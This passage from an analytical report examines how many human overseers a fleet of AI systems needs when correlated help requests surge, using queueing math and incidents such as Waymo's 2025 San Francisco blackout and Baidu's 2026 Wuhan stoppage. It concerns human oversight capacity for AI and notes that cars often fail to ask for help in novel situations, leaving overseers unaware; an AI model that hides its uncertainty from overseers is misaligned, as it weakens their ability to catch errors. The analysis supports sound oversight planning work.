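| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the correlation between centers is 0.1, merging 100 of them removes two-thirds of the safety staffing, and adding another 9,900 removes little more. The share that remains can never fall below √*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so merging any number of these centers removes no larger a share than merging 1/*r* independent ones, which is 10 in this case.

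In the earlier example, 100 separate centers with a load of 100 each need about 1,280 extra people in total for a 10% target. A merged center needs about 130 if the loads are independent and about 420 if their correlation is 0.1. Merging still saves about 860 people in the correlated case, but a manager who assumed independence would schedule about 290 too few. By the normal approximation, about 35% of requests would then wait instead of 10%.

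Pooling still reduces safety staffing when requests arrive in batches, as long as the batches at different centers are independent. If each of the 100 centers receives its own batches of 100, they need about 9,100 safety staff in total when run separately and about 910 when merged. If the same event sends a batch to every center at once, the merged center receives batches of 10,000, and merging doesn't reduce safety staffing.

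### Correlations too small to notice

A shared cause can make the total number of requests from a large pool much more variable, even when the correlation between any two sources is tiny. Suppose 10,000 cars each make 0.1 help requests an hour on average, and the rate for the whole fleet varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. Almost all the variation in a single car's requests is chance, so the correlation between two cars is only about 0.001. The hourly total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 105, compared with 32 if the cars were independent.

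Detecting that correlation of 0.001 by comparing two cars would take about four million hours of records. It is much easier to detect in the fleet's total, where it raises the dispersion ratio from 1 to 11. A planner should therefore estimate the shared variation from errors in forecasting the total.

The call-center data described earlier give a rough idea of realistic correlations. In New York, the variance of calls to the 311 line grew as the mean to the power 1.21, so a hundredfold increase in calls would multiply the variance by about 263. Merging 100 equal streams has the same effect if their correlation is 0.016. The highest exponent at the large Israeli bank, 1.75, corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. A merged center would need about 16% of the total safety staffing of 100 separate centers at the New York correlation, and 56% at the bank's.

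These estimates are indirect and have the same weaknesses as the exponents, which compare different hours at one service and may include predictable differences between days. They still suggest that the saving from a larger pool can vary a lot between services.

### Choosing what to pool

The correlation depends on which sources share a pool as well as on how many there are. Suppose 100 centers fall into ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. The total has a standard deviation 23 times that of one center. If all 100 had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the figure would be 71 times. A support company therefore gains more by adding customers in a city with different weather and a different power grid than by adding the same number in a city it already serves. If all the customers run the same software, spreading them across cities protects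 the company from a local storm but not from a faulty update.

A pool is most useful when a surge affects only a few of its members. If one center's load jumps from 100 to 200, its 13 spare people can't absorb the increase, but a merged center with 420 spare people can. If every center's load doubles, the merged center has 10,000 extra requests in progress, far more than its 420 spare people can handle.

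A planner can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of surge to expect. A value of 0.1 could come from small shared changes in demand every day. It could also come from centers whose loads are independent on 99 days out of 100 and all rise by a third on the other day. In the second case, a merged center with 10,420 people would have more than enough staff on ordinary days but be about 2,900 people short on the day of the shock.

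## Do copies of one AI model ask for help at the same time?

Copies of one AI system produce a surge of help requests only when many of them meet the same situation and become unsure about it in the same way at about the same time.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and half of them meet an unfamiliar situation in which a copy requests help 20% of the time. The overseers then receive 100 requests on average. If each request takes six minutes, they keep one person busy when spread over ten hours, ten people when they all come within an hour, and nearly 100 when they come within a minute or two.

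Across many situations, an average of 100 copies ask for help whether the 500 copies decide independently or always agree, but the spread around that average differs. If they decide independently, the number asking has a standard deviation of about 9. If they always reach the same decision, either all 500 ask or none do, and the standard deviation is 200. The formula for merged centers gives the standard deviation for cases in between.

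| Correlation between two copies' decisions | Average number of requests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |

A planner can't estimate this correlation from a single event. If 100 of the 500 copies ask for help, all 500 may have had a 20% chance of asking, or those 100 may have been in conditions, such as heavy rain, where every copy would have asked.

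### The San Francisco outage

The San Francisco power outage of December 20, 2025, caused the best-documented surge of this kind. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo (2026) described the effect on its driverless taxis in a filing to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant (Waymo's term for an overseer) that it may go. It waits in place for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

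The table combines Waymo's account with the city's records, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
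| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Many copies of the same software encountered dark traffic signals for about five hours without a surge in help requests. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain blamed the later surge on the scale of the blackout by evening, combined with the cars' cautious driving at fully dark intersections. The surge also began at about sunset, although Waymo has not named darkness as a cause.

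During those 11 hours the fleet had 1,593 stops in the area, about two for each car. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 64.

Waymo says that some of these stops came from heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behavior or ordinary delays at a merge rather than from dark signals. It also says that it can't always tell, without an expert review, whether a stopped car needed the help it got. The count also leaves out every request answered within two minutes, so it is a poor measure of how many requests the assistants received. Waymo has not given that number.

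The cars didn't ask for help at every dark signal. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the outage, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at such signals, at least three crossings in four went ahead without a two-minute wait. An event can cause a surge just by raising every car's chance of asking. Once the power was out, the requests may even have been independent, like Poisson arrivals at a much higher rate, as in the mixed Poisson model.

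### Why the answers took so long

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo itself described a "concentrated spike" of requests that created a backlog, which supports this view.

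But the published numbers don't fully explain a backlog of that size. If all 7,000 crossings had led to requests, and each had taken a minute to answer, as Daw and colleagues assumed for driverless cars, the work would have totaled about 117 hours. Seventy people, the number Waymo had on duty at a typical moment two months later, could have finished it in less than two hours. At five minutes per request, they would have needed more than eight hours. So requests probably took much longer than a minute, or they were concentrated in a short period, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer them, or something other than the number of requests slowed the answers.

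In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests several possible explanations for the last of these, all labeled as speculation. The cars may have lost their wireless connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks. The cars may have rejected the advice they received. Or Waymo may have handled the queue of requests badly, for instance in how it ranked, assigned and reassigned them. Smith has seen poor queue handling elsewhere in the industry and warns that it can cause delays well beyond those caused by a staff shortage.

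Smith also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, the order in which requests are answered matters, because freeing the car at the front may free those behind it, while answering a car in the middle achieves nothing. Slow answers could then have caused further stops, as in the self-exciting process described earlier. Waymo accepts that its waiting cars added to the congestion, and it lists congestion among the causes of the stops. The backlog may therefore have caused some of the 1,593 stops, although nobody outside the company can say how many.

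Problems continued after Waymo suspended the service, because cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections to get back and Waymo let passengers finish their trips. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, but reports lag behind events because people tend to call only when a car has been in the way for some time. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

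### A second queue at the hotline

The outage also left people waiting for help with the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, says that most of this time was spent on hold but cannot document it in detail.

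On average, about one dispatcher was on the line with Waymo's hotline half the time, so a handful of free people at Waymo could have answered nearly all the calls immediately. Either very few people staffed the hotline, or the surge of requests from the cars was keeping them busy too. Waymo has a US team specially certified for tasks such as coordinating with emergency responders. If the hotline depends on that team, emergency callers were competing for far fewer people than the company's total staff.

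The hotline had also failed in a smaller emergency. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. This suggests that the December surge worsened an existing weakness.

The outage also raised demand on the dispatchers. They received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. If daily calls followed a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation would be about 53, and that day's total would be 23 standard deviations above the mean. The fire department's calls were 58% above average. While on hold with Waymo, a dispatcher could not work on the city's own queue, which was unusually long that day.

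The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit in seven incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. First responders recorded at least four cases in which they moved a car themselves, but Waymo knew of only two. SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. That is plausible, so the count of 42 is more useful for showing how unusual the evening was than for estimating how many cars caused trouble.

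### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo disclosed in its post *Advice, not control* (February 17, 2026) that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

The number of assistants on duty on the night of the outage may have been different, because the fleet was smaller then, at a little over 2,500 vehicles according to RTÉ. The assistants also had to serve every city where Waymo operated, not only San Francisco. This helps in a local event, because all the spare assistants in the worldwide pool can serve one city.

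The number of spare staff depends on the usual rate of requests, which isn't public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-car companies how often their cars need assistance, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

Waymo's other figures narrow the range very little. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At the test-car rate that Daw and colleagues used, one request every 11,154 miles, the whole fleet would request help about twice an hour, which is too little work to occupy 70 people. At the other extreme, if all 70 were always busy with one-minute requests, they would handle 4,200 an hour, or one for about every six miles. The true rate must be between these two, which differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

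The test-car figure, which measures how often a car needed a human to step in, is probably far too low for routine confirmations like those at dark signals. If so, Daw and colleagues' staffing estimates for whole cities are too low for a service that works like Waymo's. The surge the assistants can absorb also depends on their ordinary load. If 10 of the 70 are usually busy, the group can handle a fivefold rise in requests, but if 50 are usually busy, a 40% rise is enough to start a backlog.

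### When a fault stops the cars

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) states that the police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

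Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which set off an automatic safety stop. That would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it isn't an official finding.

In San Francisco, the cars had asked people for help because they were uncertain about the road. In Wuhan, a shared fault stopped the cars regardless of road conditions. They all depended on one system, so they could stop together even if they were in different places and assessed their surroundings differently. Such a failure can be more sudden than a change in the outside world, because cars reach a row of dark intersections one after another but can all lose a central service in the same second.

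The passengers then called for help, with widely varying results. One waited ten minutes for promised staff, then pressed the emergency button and within about 20 seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. Another had to phone more than 20 times after the car's system repeatedly cut off calls from its emergency button, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Information Age quotes a journalist whose contact needed 30 minutes to get through. A man interviewed in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* had been in his car for almost two hours, with trucks passing on both sides.

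Differences like these are common when phone lines are overloaded and callers keep redialing, because whoever happens to call when a line becomes free gets through.

Reaching an employee wasn't always enough, either. One passenger reached several, and each said that a specialist was on the way. The staff who travel to stopped cars are a separate group, so more people on the phones would have reassured the passengers but not moved the cars. Traveling staff also need far longer for each request than someone at a screen. If a crew needs 30 minutes per car, including the drive, 10 crews need five hours for 100 cars.

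Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls the San Francisco incident probably the closest parallel to the one in Wuhan. The two had similar effects on traffic, but a planner would draw different lessons from them, because fewer confirmation requests would have helped in San Francisco and made no difference in Wuhan.

### Later incidents in 2026

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, as crowds left a fireworks show. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) also reports that many people in the area lost cell phone service. Waymo said that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several of its vehicles.

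Koopman warned that a car without a connection can't get help, and that Waymo's few dozen assistants would be too few to free 100 cars stuck at once. The concerns are fair, but nobody has shown that either problem occurred on July 4. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and an assistant's advice can't get a car out of a jam.

Lost phone service also changes when requests reach the queue. While the cars are offline, the assistants see fewer requests than usual and might conclude that all is well. If 50 cars are waiting for help when the network returns, their requests arrive together, even though the cars got stuck at different times.

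Heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on November 18. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. That account mentions only two stranded cars, one of which blocked a flooded intersection. Like the outage, a storm affects many cars at once, but forecasters can usually predict it, unlike a substation fire.

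Other failures shared a weakness but did not happen at the same time. RTÉ reported in December 2025 that Waymo was updating its software after officials in Texas counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year in which its cars had illegally passed school buses. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways because its cars had driven into work zones. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Nineteen similar mistakes spread over several months would barely lengthen a queue, even if each had begun with a request for help.

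A car may also make such a mistake without asking for help. In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Koopman says that driverless cars often don't ask for help because they fail to recognize that a situation is new to them. All the copies share this weakness and none of them reports it, so the overseers get no surge of requests to alert them to the problem.

### Shared errors among language models

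The closest measurements for language models are of mistakes, not requests for help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

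Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike*, used a stricter measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

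Both studies compare different models. Copies of one model have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), so they should agree even more on the same question. But two copies at work rarely see exactly the same question, because each has its own instructions, files and conversation. Most systems also choose their words partly at random. The correlation between copies could therefore be lower in ordinary use than in a test with identical questions.

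Models that make the same mistakes also won't necessarily ask for help at the same time. A model asks for help when something leads it to treat a case as doubtful, so two copies could confidently make all the same mistakes and never send a request. The 60% figure is good evidence that models share weaknesses, but a planner can't use it as the correlation between help requests.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Agents' own questions can therefore make up a large share of the occasions on which a person gets involved. But the figure is an average over many sessions, and it would be the same whether the questions came evenly through the week or all in one morning.

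An agent's questions go to whoever gave it the task. If 1,000 programmers each run one agent and all the agents ask at once, each programmer has one question to answer and no queue forms. A queue can form when one person runs many agents, or when a company sends its agents' questions to a central team instead.

None of this evidence covers timing, which depends largely on how the agents work. Suppose 2,000 agents running on the same model use one accounting website to process invoices, and the site changes its login page one morning. If a fifth of the agents ask what to do, the central team receives 400 requests, each taking three minutes. If every agent visits the site once during an eight-hour day, at a random time, the requests keep two or three people busy. If every agent visits it every five minutes, all 400 requests arrive within five minutes, and answering them without delay would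 take about 240 people.

A company could measure this from its own logs by calculating the dispersion ratio of its request counts, as researchers have done for call centers.

### Updates as a cause of surges

An update can cause a surge even if nothing changes in the outside world. Suppose a system scores its uncertainty about each decision and asks for help when the score passes a threshold. If the scores follow a normal curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, the system asks about 0.13% of the time. If an update lowers the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations, it asks about 0.62% of the time, or 4.6 times as often. A center with a staff of 113 for a load of 100 then faces a load of 460.

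| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of decisions that lead to a request | Load at a center that had a load of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 100 |
| 2.9 | 0.19% | 138 |
| 2.75 | 0.30% | 221 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 460 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 1,685 |

Even the smallest change in the table is more than this center can handle. This is because requests come from the far end of the curve, where a small shift in the threshold takes in many more cases. A newly trained model may have the same effect, without anyone changing the threshold, if it gives higher uncertainty scores to the same situations.

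Every copy that receives the update changes in the same way, so a larger pool gives no protection. Unlike the surge from a power outage, the extra requests continue until the company reverses the change, improves the model or finds more staff.

Cars in driverless fleets already share software updates. Waymo (2023) describes regular updates that improve driving "across our entire fleet". After the San Francisco outage, the company announced fleet-wide updates that give its cars information about power failures so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a documented case of one update changing when every car asks for help, although the aim was to reduce requests.

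The public record has no equally clear case of an AI update that flooded overseers with requests. This is weak evidence that such surges are rare, because the companies keep their request rates secret, and a surge that only slowed answers for an afternoon would leave no visible sign such as blocked streets.

The best comparison comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

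Many of the computers could not restart normally, so somebody had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need more than two million hours of work. None of the computers had signaled uncertainty, so the event was closer to Wuhan than to San Francisco. The work fell on thousands of separate IT departments, and few could borrow staff from one another because most had the same problem that day. Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not fix the machines that were already down, and some companies needed days to repair them.

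## How large a reserve is worth keeping for a rare surge across a whole fleet?

A staff that is ample on an ordinary day can fall far behind in a surge. In a hypothetical fleet, 70 overseers are on duty for 3,000 copies of one AI system. Each copy asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes one minute. The numbers of copies and overseers match those Waymo gave in February 2026, but the request rate and answer time are assumptions.

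The fleet makes 50 requests a minute, so the load is 50. If the requests are independent, about one in 200 has to wait.

Suppose one event makes 800 copies ask for help at once. The overseers can give 70 answers a minute and need 50 of them for ordinary requests. That leaves 20 a minute for the backlog, which clears after 800/20 = 40 minutes. If the overseers answer in order of arrival, the last of the 800 waits about 11 minutes (800/70), but the queue lasts much longer because ordinary requests keep joining it behind the surge. In all, about 2,800 requests wait an average of nearly six minutes, and 2,000 of them are ordinary requests.

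Sixty overseers would clear the backlog in 80 minutes, and 90 would clear it in 20. The fleet would need about 850 people, 12 times its usual staff, to start on all 800 requests immediately.

### Copies that ask again

So far we have assumed that each affected copy asks only once. But in a power outage, a car that gets an answer at one dark intersection may soon reach another and need help again. Suppose each of the 800 affected copies asks every six minutes for as long as the event lasts, while the other 2,200 still ask once an hour. Together they make 170 requests a minute, 100 more than the overseers can answer.

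How the backlog grows depends on what each copy of the software agent does while it waits for an answer. If a copy files its question and moves on to other work, it can have many unanswered questions at once, and the backlog grows by 6,000 an hour. A copy that stops until it gets an answer can have only one request in the queue, so the backlog can never exceed the number of copies.

In practice it levels off well below 3,000. If every copy stops while it waits, and *W* is the wait in minutes, the affected copies ask every 6 + *W* minutes and the others every 60 + *W*. The queue is steady when requests arrive as fast as the overseers answer them:

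800/(6 + *W*) + 2,200/(60 + *W*) = 70.

This gives a wait of about 14 minutes, with about 970 requests in the queue. At any moment, three-quarters of the affected copies and a fifth of the rest are stopped. Stopping keeps the queue from growing only because much of the fleet is no longer working. Fifty more overseers would cut the wait to about three and a half minutes. Eliminating the wait would take about 170 people, plus a small margin for random variation.

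Stopping also helps a little in the original surge, where each copy asks once. Copies in the queue make no new requests, so the backlog clears in about 31 minutes instead of 40.

Stopped cars can also block others and cause more requests, as in the self-exciting bursts described earlier. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described lines of driverless cars stuck behind one that "doesn't know what to do", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

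### A cost rule for two levels of demand

The newsvendor rule depends on the chance of needing one more person. With only two levels of demand, normal and surge, that chance does not fall gradually as the staff grows. It equals the share of time spent in surge, *p*, for every person between the normal level and the surge level. An extra person is therefore worth having only if

*p* × (requests answered per hour) × (cost of an unanswered request) > hourly cost of the person.

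This test gives the same result for every extra person, up to the full size of the surge, so the service should keep a reserve large enough for the whole surge if the first person passes and no reserve otherwise.

Suppose an overseer costs $30 an hour and each unanswered request costs $200, counting the harm to everyone affected. In a surge, an extra overseer answers 60 requests an hour, which saves $12,000. The break-even value of *p* is 30/12,000, or 0.25%, which is about 22 hours of surge a year.

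Surge demand of 170 requests a minute would require 100 extra people. Keeping them on duty around the clock costs about $26.3 million a year, and they save $1.2 million in each hour of surge. Every surge in the table is assumed to last five hours.

| Surges a year | Share of time in surge | Saving from 100 extra people | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | $6 million | 0 |
| 4 | 0.23% | $24 million | 0 |
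| 5 | 0.29% | $30 million | 100 |
| 10 | 0.57% | $60 million | 100 |

The best reserve jumps from zero to 100 people when *p* rises by 0.06 percentage points. No planner can know *p* that precisely. If surges occur independently and a fleet had four last year, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average is about 1 to 10 a year.

Near the break-even point, a wrong choice costs little because both options cost about the same. Mistakes are expensive when they are made far from that point. At ten surges a year, a fleet without a reserve loses about $34 million more than one with 100 extra people.

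If on-call staff receive a tenth of the wage for being available and miss the first half hour of each surge, keeping them breaks even at about two and a half hours of surge a year.

### Why past surges are a poor guide to the next

The size of the next surge is even harder to estimate than its probability. If nothing about a fleet changes from year to year, next year's largest surge is equally likely to rank anywhere among the yearly maximums. After *n* years of records, the chance that it breaks the record is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or one in three after two years. The records are also little help in estimating how far a new record would exceed the old one.

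Real fleets also change as they grow and as operators try to fix the cause of the last surge, as Waymo did after the San Francisco outage. The next large incident in the city, the July 4 gridlock, had a different cause. KQED reported that more than 30 of the stuck cars were in the only parking area for the fireworks show. Hiring enough people to confirm that cars could cross dark intersections would have helped little that night.

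Planners can misjudge the size of even a well-documented surge. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the December outage. Waymo reported a similar number of stops, about two for each car in the area. A planner who mistook stops for cars would prepare for a surge almost twice as large as the actual one.

### Limits, stress tests and drills

One alternative to estimating the next surge is to staff for the largest one possible. If copies stop while they wait, the largest possible queue is the whole fleet. If 3,000 copies are waiting and each answer takes one minute, 70 overseers reach the last copy after about 43 minutes. Reaching it within five minutes would require 600 overseers. This approach doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it requires a very large staff for an event that may never happen.

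A milder approach, minimax regret, limits the possible regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the planner assumes only that surges will average between 1 and 10 a year. The regret could reach about $34 million a year with no reserve and about $20 million with 100 extra people. A reserve of about 63 people keeps it below $13 million across that range. This method gives a compromise where the cost rule gives all or nothing, but the result depends heavily on the assumed range.

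A stress test checks whether a given staff can handle a chosen scenario, but does not estimate how likely that scenario is. The table covers several stress tests of the hypothetical fleet, all of which assume that ordinary requests continue as usual.

| Scenario | Longest wait for a surge request | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 800 copies ask at once | 11 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,600 copies ask at once | 23 minutes | 80 minutes |
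| 800 copies, and 10 of the 70 overseers are missing | 13 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 800 copies, and each surge request takes three minutes | 34 minutes | 2 hours |
| 800 copies, three-minute requests, 10 overseers missing | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 800 copies, and 20 overseers are missing | 16 minutes | never, at the usual load |

Losing ten overseers delays recovery as much as doubling the surge, because it halves the spare capacity. Such tests can expose a weakness unrelated to the size of the surge. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If half of the hypothetical fleet's overseers worked at one foreign site and lost their connection, the remaining 35 would fall behind by 15 requests a minute, even on an ordinary day.

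These calculations assume that people respond as planned, which only a drill can check. In its January 2026 filing, Waymo described incident managers who work around the clock and a network of more than 100 specialists available at any hour. It had also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A drill could show how soon someone acts on the alert and how many of the specialists can answer requests from cars. An operator could run one at a quiet hour by adding simulated requests to the real queue.

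### Who pays for the waiting

The break-even point depends on whose losses count. Suppose each unanswered request causes a loss of $200, of which the operator bears $40 in refunds, lost fares and recovery work, and other people bear $160. An operator that counts only its own losses breaks even at about 110 hours of surge a year instead of 22. If surges total between 22 and 110 hours a year, it will keep no reserve, even though 100 extra people would be worth their cost to everyone as a whole. Economists call such a loss to outsiders an externality. Charging the operator $160 per unanswered request would make it bear the full loss, but this would work only if people could count those requests and agree on the harm.

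Some of the losses in the San Francisco outage fell on outsiders. Besides the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, SFMTA describes a Waymo car blocking one of the crews at a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 p.m., the city had sent driverless-car companies its first message to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

When a car blocks an emergency scene, firefighters first try hand signals, then the car's speaker or microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may hand control to the firefighters, who then in effect serve as a reserve that the company doesn't pay for. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives agreed with officials that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA. They declined to say when Waymo would have enough capacity to respond faster.

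### What regulators ask for

In its February 2026 filing, San Francisco's SFMTA proposed that the state require operators of driverless fleets to have emergency plans, with requirements that grow in proportion to the fleet. Operators would consult local agencies on the plans, update them as fleets or service areas grow, and test them with the city. The tests would include tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, and sometimes exercises on the road. Proportional requirements are right if an event stops a fixed share of the cars, but they would be too strict if the cars' requests for help were independent.

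Mayor Daniel Lurie repeated the demand in July, after the fireworks. He wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". According to EVwire, his proposal would require operators to prove through testing that they can handle unusually heavy traffic and demand. The mayor has little authority to set such standards himself.

Waymo supports emergency planning but opposes uniform rules for it. In a reply to the state commission, reprinted in the labor union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo argues that each company should design a plan around its own technology and organization, and that operators should keep control of decisions about their fleets during an emergency. It also opposed a fixed response time for passengers' calls, such as the three-minute maximum Los Angeles had suggested. Waymo says it typically answers within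 one minute but expects staffing and response times to change as fleets grow.

This argument has some merit, because a rule based on today's request rate could soon require the wrong number of people. But accepting it would require outsiders to trust staffing decisions they can't check, since the companies keep their request rates secret.

California has acted mainly on communication and paperwork. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that rules approved in April require companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That limit doesn't apply to requests from the cars. A state bill, SB 1246, would go further. A version summarized by the Legislature would give operators five minutes to move an obstructing car that can still drive, and 30 minutes if it needs a crew or a tow truck. If 800 cars in the hypothetical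 fleet stopped in traffic and needed only an answer, meeting the five-minute limit would take at least 160 overseers.

In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo expand to more of the state. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) says that staff asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders, and the staff judged the answer responsive. They were checking that the passenger safety plan was complete, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the overseers could handle a surge.

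San Diego's transit agency had protested that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage. The commission's staff ruled the protest out of scope, saying that the Department of Motor Vehicles handles road safety and that broader policy belonged in the commission's rulemaking. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in that rulemaking three weeks later, covers exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not emergency planning.

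Texas requires less. Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires them to give the state a plan that tells emergency workers how to reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. The law doesn't set a number of specialists or a response time, and it bars cities from adding their own rules. The state can restrict or withdraw an authorization when a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It is unlikely to act in other cases, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, so a traffic jam that delays thousands of people but injures nobody would probably bring no penalty.

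### The case against a large idle reserve

A reserve for rare surges is idle almost all the time. If the hypothetical fleet gave 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo's does, 100 extra overseers would add about $1.26 to the cost of each ride. According to Human Progress (2026), a website that champions technological progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, the fleet would need 1,000 people. They could start on all 800 surge requests at once, but the extra staff would add almost $12 to the cost of each ride.

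Human Progress takes Waymo's much smaller staff as evidence that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is a good argument against a fixed ratio, since cars that rarely need help require few staff on an ordinary day. But it doesn't show how many people the fleet needs when hundreds of cars need help at once.

Extra overseers would also get less practice. When 70 people share the usual requests, each answers about 43 an hour, but with 170 people each would answer about 18. More overseers also can't recharge an empty battery, clear a jammed road or repair a central system that has stopped every car.

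The strongest argument for a smaller reserve is that the same money may do more elsewhere. In the 40-minute example, total waiting time is the square of the surge's size, divided by twice the spare capacity. Halving the surge from 800 requests to 400 therefore cuts it by three-quarters, as much as hiring 60 more overseers would.

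## How can a surge be made smaller before it reaches people?

The 800 requests in the hypothetical fleet's surge share a cause, so many of them may need the same answer. If software detects which ones do, one overseer can answer hundreds of copies at once while the others keep up with ordinary requests.

### One answer for many requests

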